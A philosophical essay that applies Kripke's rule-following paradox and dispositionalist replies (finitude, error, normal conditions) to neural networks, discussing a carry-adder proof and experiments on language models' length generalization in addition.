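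Podlaskowski finds two gaps in this. First, the speaker also has to take the columns in the right order, and keeping her place takes memory and attention. Someone with poor attention and almost no working memory could add any single column but would get lost in a sum of ten columns, and anyone would get lost in a sum of a trillion. Second, some tasks don't break up into small steps. To infer "p" from "p and q", a reasoner has to deal with the whole of p, and p may be a sentence too long for anybody to read.

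His remedy is to leave the speaker's limits out of the description rather than imagine a speaker without them. To *idealize* is to replace a real quantity with a false one, and to *abstract* is to leave the quantity out. A physicist idealizes by treating the weight on a pendulum as having no size, and abstracts by not mentioning the pendulum's temperature. There are many ways to idealize the speaker's memory, and anyone who picks a speaker with a larger memory who goes on adding, over one who starts to quadd, has assumed that she meant addition. Abstracting doesn't require this choice, because there is only one way to leave memory out.

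This works only if memory is separable from the ability to add. Podlaskowski cites research on mental arithmetic as evidence that the brain has distinct subsystems for the two. He concedes that a neural network may be different, because its memory depends on the number of its units and their weights, so ignoring the limits on its memory means ignoring part of the network. Engineers can check whether the two are separable in each kind of network, which is harder to do with a brain.

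### Everything that fits in the window

A language model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at a time. Suppose a model has 12 tokens (the ten digits, "+" and "=") and a window of 300. The number of different texts it can take in is finite, though it has 324 digits. A problem that adds two 99-digit numbers just fits, because the question and answer together need up to 3 × 99 + 3 = 300 tokens.

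A quus-like function could give the sum for every pair of numbers that fits in the model's context window along with its sum, and 5 for every other pair. If the model correctly answers every question that fits, the complete table of its outputs agrees with both addition and this function. It agrees equally well with functions that give any other values for the remaining pairs. We can read a model's limit from its specifications, but we can only guess where a person's dispositions to add run out.

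One response is to accept the limit and say that the model computes addition only over the pairs of numbers that fit in its context window, which is a determinate, finite function. This is often the right description for engineering purposes, as it is for an eight-digit pocket calculator. Oddly, though, the model would then compute a different function if a developer doubled the window and changed nothing else. Applied to people, the same policy would also make the meaning of "plus" vary with each speaker's memory and health, so hardly any two people would mean the same thing by it.

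Theorists usually prefer to remove the limit. Because real transformers have a bounded context, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) studies "limit transformers", which have an infinite one. The paper requires that their position codes repeat at a fixed interval and that certain effects of one token on another depend only on the distance between them. These assumptions determine how the model treats positions that no real model has. They are reasonable for proving theorems, but a limit transformer is an enlarged machine, so Boghossian could ask the same question about it as about the faster Golf.

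### A machine that adds numbers of any length

The dispositionalist's best case is a machine that does not need enlarging. It reads two numbers one column at a time, from the right, and stores only the carry, so its two states are carry 0 and carry 1. If the digits in the column are a and b and the current carry is c, it works as follows.

1. Compute t = a + b + c.
2. If t is 10 or more, write t − 10 and set the carry to 1.
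3. Otherwise write t and set the carry to 0.

Someone pads the shorter number with zeros on the left, then adds one more column of zeros to the left of both numbers. For 68 + 57, the machine starts with carry 0 and reads 8 and 7. The total t is 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. It then reads 6 and 5, so t is 12, and it writes 2 and carries 1. In the last column t is 1, so it writes 1, and the result is 125.

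A proof by induction shows that this works for numbers of every length. Let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs, S the number formed by the k digits written so far, and c the current carry. The claim is that after k columns

A + B = S + c × 10ᵏ

Before the first column, everything is 0 and the claim holds. Suppose it holds after k columns, so that A + B = S + c × 10ᵏ for the digits read so far, and the next digits are a and b. Reading them adds (a + b) × 10ᵏ to the left side, which becomes S + t × 10ᵏ, where t = a + b + c. The machine splits t into a written digit d and a new carry c′, with t = d + 10c′, so the left side equals S + d × 10ᵏ + c′ × 10ᵏ⁺¹. The first two terms are the number the machine has now written, so the claim holds after k + 1 columns. Since t is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, the carry never exceeds 1. The extra column of zeros leaves the carry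 at 0, so A + B = S.

A tiny neural network can do the same job with two of the ReLU units used earlier for quus:

c′ = ReLU(t − 9) − ReLU(t − 10)

d = t − 10c′

This is a *recurrent* network, which applies the same weights at every step and passes a result to the next. No number in it exceeds 19, so bfloat16 represents all of them exactly, and the network makes no rounding error in any column of any sum. The one-unit plus network gave the wrong answer in that format at 256 + 1.

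It also fills the gap that Podlaskowski found in the appeal to small steps. The machine stores only the carry, not the number of columns it has done, so its trillionth column takes no more memory than its tenth. A machine that switched to a quus-like rule would need more memory. To add correctly for 1,000 columns and then drop every carry, it would have to count the columns, which takes at least 1,000 states, while the adder has only two.

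However, the proof is about a table of rules, and the machine is a physical object. The proof applies to the machine only if someone keeps supplying columns and the machine keeps following the table, which no real machine will do for ever. Boghossian makes this objection to a similar proposal about the brain: any part of it that houses the rule for addition will eventually break down instead of giving an answer. That alone doesn't seem decisive, since the glass would also have crumbled on the way to Alpha Centauri. The adder is more like the glass than the tortoise, because we have to imagine it lasting longer but not being bigger or more capable.

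The skeptic does better to ask what counts as the machine still working. Boghossian borrows Stabler's example of a plain wire that transmits electrical pulses. If pulses stand for numbers, a wire that transmits what it receives computes the function that returns every number unchanged. Suppose the wire melts after 57 pulses. We would say that it would have transmitted the 58th if it had remained a conductor. But someone could have wanted a device that conducts 57 pulses and then disconnects. For them, the melted wire is working normally, and a wire that transmitted a 58th pulse would be faulty. Boghossian argues, as Kripke did about machines that break down, that the designer's intentions decide which conditions are normal. So the proof shows that the machine gives the sum at every length if it follows its table, but not why following the table should count as normal.

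### Why the same defense fails for multiplication

Kripke discussed machines of this kind in a 1984 lecture in Austria, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports from a transcript. He was arguing against the idea that mental states are like the states of a program the brain runs. He pointed out that a realistic comparison would be with a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other storage, and explained that finite automata can add but cannot multiply.

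A finite automaton can't multiply numbers of arbitrary length. Suppose an automaton with 50 states reads two numbers from the right, one column at a time, and writes one digit of their product for each column. To multiply 1,000 by 1,000, it reads three columns of zeros, then a column with two 1s, and after that only zeros. The answer is 1,000,000, so after the column with the 1s it must write two zeros and then a 1. For 10,000 times 10,000, it must write three zeros and then a 1. From the column with the 1s on, the input is the same in both cases, so only the automaton's state can determine how long it waits before writing the final 1. With 50 states it can produce at most 50 different waits, but multiplying every power of ten by itself requires infinitely many.

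An automaton that multiplies small numbers correctly will therefore get some larger ones wrong, however long it lasts. A machine that multiplies all numbers needs unlimited storage, as in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with an endless tape. Kripke replied that a Turing machine is really a program and that every physical device that runs it is imperfect. Such a device fits "nultiplication" as well as it fits multiplication. Nultiplication is Burgess's name for a function that gives the product for numbers below N and 0 otherwise, where N is a power of ten safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe.

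The dispositionalist therefore does need the faster Golf for multiplication. It would be strange if a person could determinately mean addition but not multiplication just because the two require different numbers of states. A dispositionalist could accept that result or follow Podlaskowski in leaving storage out of the description. A person who multiplies by hand uses paper for storage, and a language model similarly uses the text it writes on the way to an answer, but only until its context window is full.

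### The same weights on a longer input

For the recurrent adder, "the same weights on a longer input" clearly means that the network takes another step with the weights it already has. In a transformer, the meaning depends on how the designers encode the position of each token, because attention, the basic operation by which tokens influence one another, does not by itself depend on their order.

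One method is to learn a separate list of numbers for each position. A model trained on texts of up to 512 tokens has 512 lists and no list for position 513. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), these learned lists are "inherently undefined" beyond the training length. Running the model on a longer text requires new lists, and different lists will give different outputs. We can't say what this network would do with 600 tokens, just as we can't say what a speaker would do with a larger brain if nobody has specified what that brain is like.

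Relative methods instead encode the distance between two tokens. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares nine ways of handling position, including one that uses no position code. Another learns a code for each distance up to 16 and treats all longer distances as 16, so the weights determine an output for a text of any length, apart from limits on memory and precision. A third, YaRN, rescales the positions in a way that depends on the longest training input. Two models with identical training can therefore extend to longer inputs in different ways because of a choice their designers made in advance.

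This refines Podlaskowski's concession about neural networks. The limit on input length can be separated from the rest of the network if the design is recurrent or uses suitable relative position codes, but not if each position has its own learned weights. Even when the network's extension to longer inputs is well defined, it isn't guaranteed to be addition. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) illustrates the problem with a single attention unit that learns to pick out the previous token at one length. The test applies the same unit to a longer text and counts how many of the new positions still pick out the token before them.

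*Length generalization* is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites growing evidence that using a larger model or more training examples often doesn't improve it. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), even a training method that always found the simplest hypothesis that fits its examples might need impractically long examples to achieve it.

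### Addition beyond the training length

In experiments published in October 2026, Barman and colleagues measured how far trained language models fall short of the carry machine. They further trained each existing model on 50,000 addition problems, with numbers of up to n digits. They then tested them on 2,000 new problems at the trained lengths, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits longer, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted only if every digit was right, and the models always chose the most probable token.

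The researchers gave some versions extra help. For the smallest models, they sorted the input digits into columns and added a separate decoder that produced the answer from right to left. For larger ones, they kept ordinary text but added numerical features to the tokens. One model also received an "abacus" position code, which marks each digit's place within its number so that the model can match units with units and tens with tens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the six models.

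| Model | n | Version | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | plain text | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | columns | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | plain text | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | numerical features | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | plain text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | numerical features | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
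| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | abacus code | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | plain text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | numerical features | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The abacus code raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%. Barman and colleagues stress that it encodes only which digits line up, not how to carry, and they conclude that this bias accounts for most of the improvement. Models trained on the same 50,000 examples thus behaved very differently on longer numbers, depending on how they represented position.

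Better internal information about numbers did not have the same effect. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the last digit of a sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state just before it answered. The classifiers succeeded 12.7% of the time with the plain version, little better than chance, and 84.8% with the version given numerical features. That version still got only 0.1% of the longest sums right.

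They also tested models on a task even simpler than carrying. A model reads a series of positive and negative numbers and reports after each one whether all the numbers so far have been positive. Like addition, this needs only two states. They trained small transformers from scratch on series of up to 40 numbers and tested them on series of up to 100. Models that learned to write out the current state at each step stayed accurate for longer than models that learned only the answers, but their accuracy eventually collapsed too.

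### Addition with the rule supplied

The models may not have found the rule. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B and other larger models a written procedure, with no further training, which tests this possibility. The procedure is the carry machine in another form. It keeps track of the remaining digits of the two numbers, the carry and the answer so far. At each step, it removes the last digit of each number, adds these digits and the carry, and puts the last digit of the sum in front of the answer so far. For 95 + 17, the answer so far goes from nothing to "2" to "12", and the leftover carry of 1 makes it 112.

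The test had 100 problems at each of seven lengths from 5 to 35 digits. Qwen3-32B fell from 90% correct at 5 digits to 39% at 35, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%. The smaller models were below 5% by 25 digits. The rule helped Qwen3-32B with long numbers. At 35 digits it got 39% right with the rule, 26% when the prompt asked only for the answer, and 14% when the prompt asked for step-by-step work without a set procedure. The other models nearly always did worse with the rule than with the better of those two prompts. The researchers had turned off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers.

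The steps Qwen3-32B wrote show that it was mostly not following the procedure, as its five-digit sums had already suggested. It removed the last digits correctly in over 99.9% of steps. But its new answer digit was right only 14.2% of the time, and its new carry only 49.4% of the time, about what it would have got by always writing the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote states that lead to 100,000 and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Of its 594 correct sums across all lengths up to 50 digits, only 28 matched the result of its own final state.

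This bears on Blackburn's proposal, which relies on what a speaker would get by repeating her procedures. Podlaskowski quotes Martin Kusch's objection that repeating a calculation need not lead anyone toward the right result and might make the result less reliable. Qwen3-32B is a real case of a system that answers nearly all short sums correctly, even though the procedure it writes down would give the wrong function if extended.

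### Leading models on 100-digit sums

Most of these models are small, and the largest are well behind the leading ones. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested some of the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum, and its few errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result.

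The other models' errors followed patterns. In some, the model had shifted one number sideways before adding, as if misaligning the columns. In others, it had mishandled a carry in a column whose digits and incoming carry total 9 or 10. Together these two types account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens contain up to three digits, counted from the left, so at other lengths the last token is shorter than the rest.

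The errors in borderline columns fit a simple model in which each borderline column has the same small probability p of going wrong. A sum with m borderline columns then has a (1 − p)ᵐ chance of being correct. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline. If p were 2%, a 5-digit sum would typically have one borderline column and be correct 98% of the time, while a 75-digit sum would have 15 and be correct about 74% of the time. Bie and colleagues tested this model on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns. The position of the first error matched the prediction closely for some models, though several were more accurate than predicted in the last borderline column.

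### What a collapse shows

Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule for addition would apply it to longer numbers too, though its accuracy might fall gradually because of limited memory or precision. They take a sudden collapse in accuracy to show that the model had learned regularities that hold only for the lengths it was trained on.

The plain version of Qwen3-0.6B got 76% of 20-digit sums right but 0% of 21- and 22-digit sums. If it had been adding with independent slips in each column, it should have got about 74% right at 22 digits. This is strong evidence that its outputs at 21 and 22 digits do not match addition, even with occasional slips. The cause is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that longer numbers test whether a model can represent the numerals as well as whether it can add them, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

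Their inference also assumes that there is a fact about which function the network computes. Kripke's skeptic denies this, so the collapse can't support the skeptic's view. Passing the same tests would show less than failing them, because only a proof, like the one for the carry machine, covers every length.

Wrong answers don't always count against addition, either. Hardly anyone can add two 35-digit numbers in their head, and we don't conclude that people mean something else by "plus". The results for GPT-5 and its rivals make this problem sharper. If a model drops a carry in 2% of borderline columns, we can't tell from its dispositions alone which of its answers are mistakes, though it is natural to say that it adds and sometimes slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even Jared Warren, who defends dispositionalism, accepts that the problem of error must be solved before the finitude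 objection can be answered.

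## Errors, malfunctions and normal conditions

Someone who has learned column addition badly might never carry. For 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers 28. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to introduce the *error objection* to dispositionalism. We want to say that she means addition by "+" and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions fix what she means, then she means some other function, for which 28 is the correct value.

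That other function, the no-carry function, adds the digits in each column and keeps only the last digit of each total. It gives 50 for 20 and 30, as addition does, but 15 for 68 and 57, because it drops both carries. It is as exact as quus and much less odd. The order of the numbers makes no difference, adding 0 changes nothing, and every number has a partner with which it totals 0, as 19 has 91. Unlike the finitude objection, which was about sums too long for anyone to work out, the error objection is about short sums, so it would remain even if people lived for ever.

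A neural network can have the same fault. The small recurrent adder described earlier totals each column as a + b + c, where c is the carry. With w for the weight on the carry, the formula is:

t = a + b + wc

If w is 1, the network adds numbers of any length. If w is 0, it still works out each carry, but the carry has no effect on the next column. For 19 + 19, the first total is 18, so the network writes 8 and sets the carry to 1. The second total is 1 + 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, so the answer is 28. The network that learned all 3,249 sums of numbers up to 56 can't have w = 0, because the no-carry function agrees with addition on only 1,865 of them. But a network could easily end up with w = 0 if its developers generated its training examples with a faulty program.

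### Leaving out the mistakes

The obvious way for a dispositionalist to handle errors is to count only the answers a speaker would give under normal conditions, when she is sober, rested and paying attention. Lane's *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* illustrates the difficulty with an English speaker called Gertrude. She usually answers addition questions with the sum, but sometimes her answer is one too high, sometimes she rolls her eyes because she dislikes arithmetic, and hearing "57" makes her sneeze. Counting all these responses would imply that she doesn't mean addition. But excluding some because they are not the sum assumes that the sum is the correct response, which the theory was supposed to explain. Listing the disturbing factors would avoid this circularity, but they seem to have little in common except that they cause her to respond with something other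 than the sum.

Kripke himself made this charge against the suggestion that the speaker would give the sum if nothing stopped her from carrying out her intention. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, quotes his reply that this conditional is "true enough" but doesn't help, because it presupposes that she intends one function rather than another.

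The adder who never carries is sober, rested and attentive, and she still answers 28. She is a harder case than Gertrude because even a complete and non-circular list of disturbing factors would not change what dispositionalism implies about her.

### Kripke on machines that break down

Kripke extended the argument to machines in a long footnote in his 1982 book, and in lectures at Duke University and in Austria in 1984. According to Burgess, Kripke stressed in the Austrian lecture that these were his own views, not an interpretation of Wittgenstein.

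Every physical machine eventually breaks down, so a calculator's outputs fit nultiplication, which has a cut-off at some enormous number, as well as they fit multiplication. Kripke rejected the natural answer that a calculator multiplies because it would give the product if it did not malfunction. He argued that malfunctioning is not a physical property. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physicists stopped describing objects in those terms about four hundred years ago. There may well be a physical fact about whether a machine is malfunctioning *considered as* an implementation of a particular program, but we can't use that fact until we know which program to consider.

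Burgess mentions an old-fashioned mechanical adder, which carries by turning a gear. Suppose the tooth that turns the tens wheel has worn away, so 19 + 19 gives 28. The machine is broken if we consider it an adder, but it works well if we consider it a machine that adds each column without carrying. On the second view, it would be malfunctioning if grit jammed the two wheels together and produced 38.

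People seldom notice this because the machines they use have designers, whose intentions determine which program to consider. Kripke contrasted such machines with an object that "just fell from the sky". An unlabeled disk containing the network with w = 0 would be much like that object. Its finder could work out every answer the network would give and still not know whether the network was a broken adder.

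Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes a circle in which we can't know which function a machine computes without idealizing its behavior, but can idealize its behavior only if we already know which function it computes. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, applies the argument to physical computers in general. On the standard view, a computer is a physical machine that performs physical computations. If no physical fact settles which computations it performs, that definition is in doubt, and Buechner warns that we may never know what computers are. The number of rival functions also grows quickly, because the same behavior can be normal if the machine computes one function and a breakdown if it computes another. With one kind of breakdown, each step can be classified as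 normal or a breakdown, so there are 1,024 ways to classify ten steps. With two kinds, each step can be classified in three ways, so there are 59,049.

This conclusion seems too strong. The physical history of those ten steps is the same under all 1,024 classifications, which differ only in which steps they count as breakdowns. So the argument leaves the machine's behavior determinate and shows only that physics does not supply a standard for judging that behavior, though this is the result that matters for the error objection.

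### Stabler's amendment

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the standard account of computing is enough to escape the circle. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes Stabler's definition. A physical system computes a function f if it meets two conditions:

1. There is a code that matches the system's physical inputs with the inputs of f, and another that matches its physical outputs with the values of f.
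2. Physical laws guarantee that, in certain circumstances, and if the system satisfied conditions of normal operation for long enough, each input would lead to the output that stands for the correct value of f.

A calculator that wears out after a million sums can still compute addition, because the definition concerns what it would do if it kept operating normally. Ramos-Díaz agrees with Buechner that this begs the question, because what counts as normal operation depends on which function the device is supposed to compute. Boghossian gave the same reason about the melting wire.

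Stabler's definition works better for a digital network than for a wire or a gear. In normal operation, every stored bit keeps the value last written to it, and each circuit keeps producing the same output bits from the same input bits. We can state these conditions without mentioning any function on numbers. Under these conditions, and with our usual code for numbers, the network with w = 1 computes addition and the network with w = 0 computes the no-carry function.

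Someone could insist on other conditions, such as a certain bit flipping after the thousandth column, and under those the first network computes something else. Ramos-Díaz argues that nothing can follow two incompatible rules at once, since contradictory statements about what it would do would then both be true. But the statements about the network have different conditions, so they don't contradict each other, just as the same stick would float in a pond and burn in a fire. The skeptic can still ask why one set of conditions should count as normal.

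### Bit flips, chance and learned mistakes

How serious that question is depends on why a network drops its carries. One possible cause is a memory fault. The bfloat16 format stores the number 1 as 0011111110000000. If the first of the seven 1s flips to 0, the pattern stands for about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Rounding removes a number this small from any column total of 1 or more, and in a column of zeros it is too small to matter. A single flipped bit in w can therefore turn the adder into a no-carry machine. Stabler's conditions exclude this fault without mentioning addition. Some memory chips store extra check bits that let them detect and repair a flipped bit, whatever the data are for.

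A language model may also drop a carry by chance if the program running it samples at random. Developers can exclude this too, without mentioning addition, by fixing the decoding rule.

But if training itself set w to 0, nothing has interfered with the network. Its bits are as the developers wrote them, chance plays no part, and it answers 28 every time. That answer is wrong only because somebody wanted 38. The network would add if someone changed w to 1, but that does not make it disposed to add now. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) illustrates why with a diamond cup, which is not fragile even though it would break if someone first gave it the structure of ordinary glass and then struck it.

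Even a flipped bit counts as a fault only by comparison with an earlier state. If the bit flips just before the developers save the file, every copy of the network will keep its bits as saved and answer 28. Such a copy could be physically identical to a network that had learned never to carry, so only their histories would distinguish the damaged network from the badly trained one.

### Warren's stable dispositions

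Jared Warren tried to define the relevant conditions without circularity in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). For very long sums he relies, as Tennant did, on the speaker's dispositions to carry out each small step, which together he calls a composite disposition to give the sum. To deal with errors, he adds three conditions:

- A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with her general cognitive functioning.
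- A disposition is *general* if she would act on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of a given kind.
- An answer is *stable* if she keeps arriving at it when she checks and rechecks.

A speaker then means addition by "+" if, for every pair of numbers, she has a general disposition to stably give their sum in normal situations. Warren explains what interference is without mentioning addition by appealing to the circumstances in which the speaker's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. As Berg points out, this explains why oxygen does not count as interference, even though people would answer differently without it.

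The theory deals well with occasional slips. In Warren's example, a speaker forgets to carry the 1 at the 17th step of a sum. This is a mistake because, in normal situations, he has a general and stable disposition to carry at that step. The adder who never carries has no such disposition. She answers 28 in normal situations and gets 28 again when she checks, so Warren's theory implies that she means the no-carry function.

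Warren makes his position harder to defend by conceding, "I do not claim that errors are impossible in normal situations." Berg asks what makes them errors. If a speaker's dispositions in normal situations set the standard, she can't violate it by acting on them. Berg thinks Warren is trying to filter errors out, when the skeptic wanted to know what makes an answer an error at all. This seems right, and it explains why a better way of filtering out errors would not answer the skeptic.

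A network with a fixed decoding rule and fixed arithmetic gives the same answer to a question however often anyone asks, so its mistakes are as stable as its correct answers. When the program samples at random, taking the majority answer from several attempts can help, but it favors the most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. If each attempt at a sum is right with probability 0.98, the majority of five attempts is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. But if the model drops the carry in 60% of its attempts and gives the correct sum in the rest, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

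### Deviant rules that pass the test

Berg also argues that Warren's conditions fail to exclude some strange rules. One such rule applies to a speaker's successive attempts at 68 + 57. It requires the sum except at prime-numbered attempts, when it requires the quus answer. A speaker who always answers 125 breaks this rule at every prime-numbered attempt. But primes become rarer as the numbers grow, from 25 among the first 100 to 78,498 among the first million, so the proportion of her answers that break the rule approaches zero. On Berg's reading of Warren's definition, that is all stability requires.

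Warren could say that she follows the rule with the fewest exceptions, which here is addition, because it has none. However, if a speaker sometimes slips, the rule with the fewest exceptions is one on which her slips are correct. A theory on which she follows that rule would leave no errors to explain.

It is also hard to decide which answers to group together. Someone who nearly always uses "bank" for a place that keeps money can correctly use it once a year for the side of a river. Berg asks why a speaker's rare odd answers to "+" questions could not likewise be correct uses of a second word that looks the same. Lane argues that even the claim that the speaker met the sign "+" twice assumes a rule about what counts as the same sign, because no two utterances are physically alike.

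This is less of a problem for a language model, because its tokenizer turns each "+" into a number from a fixed list, and that number selects the same stored weights every time. Lane would object that a rule-follower must be conscious of following the rule, whereas a cause can operate without consciousness. Perhaps networks don't follow rules in that sense, but we could still ask which function they compute.

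Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that the skeptic's doubt applies equally to old sums and new ones. The function grus gives x + y for any question asked in the past and 5 for any question asked from now on. Even if people had already answered every possible sum, their answers would fit grus as well as plus. Guardo then presents dispositionalists with a dilemma. If a speaker's dispositions do not specify times, they fit grus as well as plus, just as that complete record does. If they do specify times, so that she is now disposed to answer 125 on her fiftieth birthday, then some state of hers must refer to that day. The skeptic can then ask what makes that state refer to her birthday rather than her wedding day.

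The argument that she must represent the date is unconvincing, because a lump of sugar would dissolve next Tuesday without representing Tuesday. A network with frozen weights and no clock will answer 68 + 57 tomorrow as it does today, because nothing in it varies with the date. It could compute grus only if it received the date as an input. Companies often include the date in a language model's prompt, but developers can then change it and see whether the answer changes.

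### Why these dispositions and not others

Suppose Warren's conditions did pick out dispositions that match addition for every pair of numbers. We could still ask, as Guardo does in an earlier paper, why those dispositions should fix what "+" means. A speaker may already be disposed to answer 5 if asked for 68 + 57 while on LSD, yet the theory counts only the dispositions that match addition as fixing what she means. Guardo calls this the problem of privilege and considers three ways to justify the choice.

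A dispositionalist cannot, without circularity, define the privileged dispositions as the ones that produce right answers. 125 is the right answer to "68 + 57" only if "+" means addition, and on this theory what "+" means depends on which dispositions are privileged.

A dispositionalist could instead count only the speaker's dispositions to answer under ideal conditions. If those conditions include a much larger brain, the speaker would no longer be using the dispositions she has, as with the diamond cup. If they include only a long life and plenty of paper and pencils, someone who always makes a certain mistake will keep making it. The dispositionalist could choose other conditions because everyone would give the sum under them, but that would again be circular.

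Guardo's last candidate is standard conditions, those in which people usually speak. It is not clear why giving an answer in those conditions should make it correct. Composite dispositions make this harder to defend. A speaker with paper and plenty of time might still be disposed to make a slip in a long sum and reach the wrong total. On Warren's theory, her disposition to perform each step correctly counts for more than the total she would actually reach. Guardo compares being disposed to perform each step correctly, but not to reach the correct total, to owning bricks but not a house.

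Guardo asks only for what we expect of other theories. When neuroscientists say that certain areas of the neocortex store general knowledge, they cite evidence from patients with brain damage and from scans, and they have at least an outline of how the storage might work. Warren shows at most that *if* correct use is what we are disposed to do under his conditions, then we are not hopelessly wrong about our own words.

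Engineers face a similar choice when they report how well a model adds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was much better at long sums when it could run code. An engineer can report both results, but anyone who wants to say which function Gemini computes needs a reason to treat one condition as normal. It would be circular to choose the condition with code because Gemini gets more sums right that way, since that assumes the function is addition. If the reason is what people want Gemini for, it is not a fact about Gemini's dispositions.

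### Elms and beeches

When a speaker in one of Berg's examples calls cows "horses" on a dark and foggy night, Warren can at least say that the conditions are not normal. But some mistakes occur in normal conditions. Berg also describes someone who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elm", in daylight, every time. Warren's theory implies that by "elm" she means *elm or beech*. Yet she believes elms and beeches are different kinds of tree. If a botanist showed her how to tell them apart, she would stop calling beeches "elms" and think she had been wrong before. On Warren's theory she would have no reason to think so, since beeches were among the trees she meant.

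Her willingness to take the botanist's word is also a disposition, and a dispositionalist could count it. Berg objects that the standard would then come from other people, not her.

An image classifier that labels beeches "elm" makes the same errors as a speaker who calls beeches "elms". But an ordinary classifier has no beliefs about whether the two trees differ and no tendency to defer to botanists. Without such further dispositions, nothing in the classifier conflicts with interpreting its label as *elm or beech*. People call its output a mistake because they know what they wanted the label to mean.

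### Båve's easy inferences

The elm example suggests that a speaker's other dispositions can count against some of her answers. Arvid Båve uses this idea to defend dispositionalism in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*. He thinks the debate has suffered because Kripke chose a very demanding disposition. A person can understand "prime" without being able to tell, of every number, whether it is prime. Understanding a word should only require making some simple and obvious inferences with it.

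Båve works this out for "and". Roughly, a thinker has the concept if she would immediately infer p from "p and q" whenever she considered doing so and had no motivating reason against it, and would likewise infer "p and q" from the separate premises p and q. A motivating reason is any reason that actually moves her, whether or not it is a good one, such as a belief in an unusual system of logic. These inferences are so easy that tired or drunk people can make them.

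The brain itself can also fail, as when a neuron does not fire. Båve allows for this by requiring only that the thinker be disposed to make the inferences sufficiently often over a long enough period. He does not add "unless there is a malfunction", because a malfunction is a departure from proper functioning, and proper functioning here would just mean making the inferences. "Sufficiently often" is vague, which he thinks is appropriate because it is also vague whether some people have a concept.

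For addition, Båve only suggests what the easy inference might be. From "there are m Fs and n Gs" and "no F is a G", one infers that there are m + n things that are F or G. He notes that even very poor adders can have the concept of addition. Suppose we show 19 apples and 19 pears to the adder who never carries. She agrees that there are 19 + 19 pieces of fruit, counts them and gets 38. If she then decides that her answer of 28 was wrong, we have good reason to say that she meant addition all along and used a bad method. If she insists that there are 38 pieces of fruit and that 19 + 19 is still 28, we should begin to suspect that she means something else.

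Of the replies to the error objection, this one seems the most promising, because it explains how an answer can be wrong by a standard the speaker herself accepts. It doesn't refute the skeptic, who can say that by "count" the speaker means *quount*. It also leaves open Guardo's question of why the inference about fruit should have more authority than the answers she gives in columns. Båve would say that the inference is obvious and definitional, but which inferences define a word depends on what the word means.

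We can't apply the fruit test to the network with w = 0, because it takes in digits, outputs digits, and does nothing else with its sums that could conflict with 28. A language model has many other dispositions. It might answer 28 but also agree that 19 apples and 19 pears make 38 pieces of fruit, and withdraw the 28 when a user points this out. Its own behavior would then give us some basis for calling 28 a mistake. It is less clear whether a language model *considers* an inference or has motivating reasons in Båve's sense.

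### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from *performance*, her actual use of it, which also depends on memory, attention and accidents. The sentence "The clerk the auditor the bank hired questioned resigned" baffles most English speakers. With time and a pencil, they can work out that the bank hired the auditor, the auditor questioned the clerk, and the clerk resigned. On Chomsky's view, they know the grammar that covers the sentence but run out of memory when they apply it.

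A tired speaker who forgets a carry may still have the competence to add, despite performing badly. Kripke objected that competence is itself a normative notion. To decide which answers are failures of performance, we must already know which rule the speaker is following.

Developers can give the distinction a practical meaning for networks. Without changing the weights, they can turn off random sampling, use more precise arithmetic or let the model write out its working. If the model then stops dropping carries, it is reasonable to say that it had the ability and that something was interfering with it. None of these changes helps the network with w = 0, so it lacks the competence to add.

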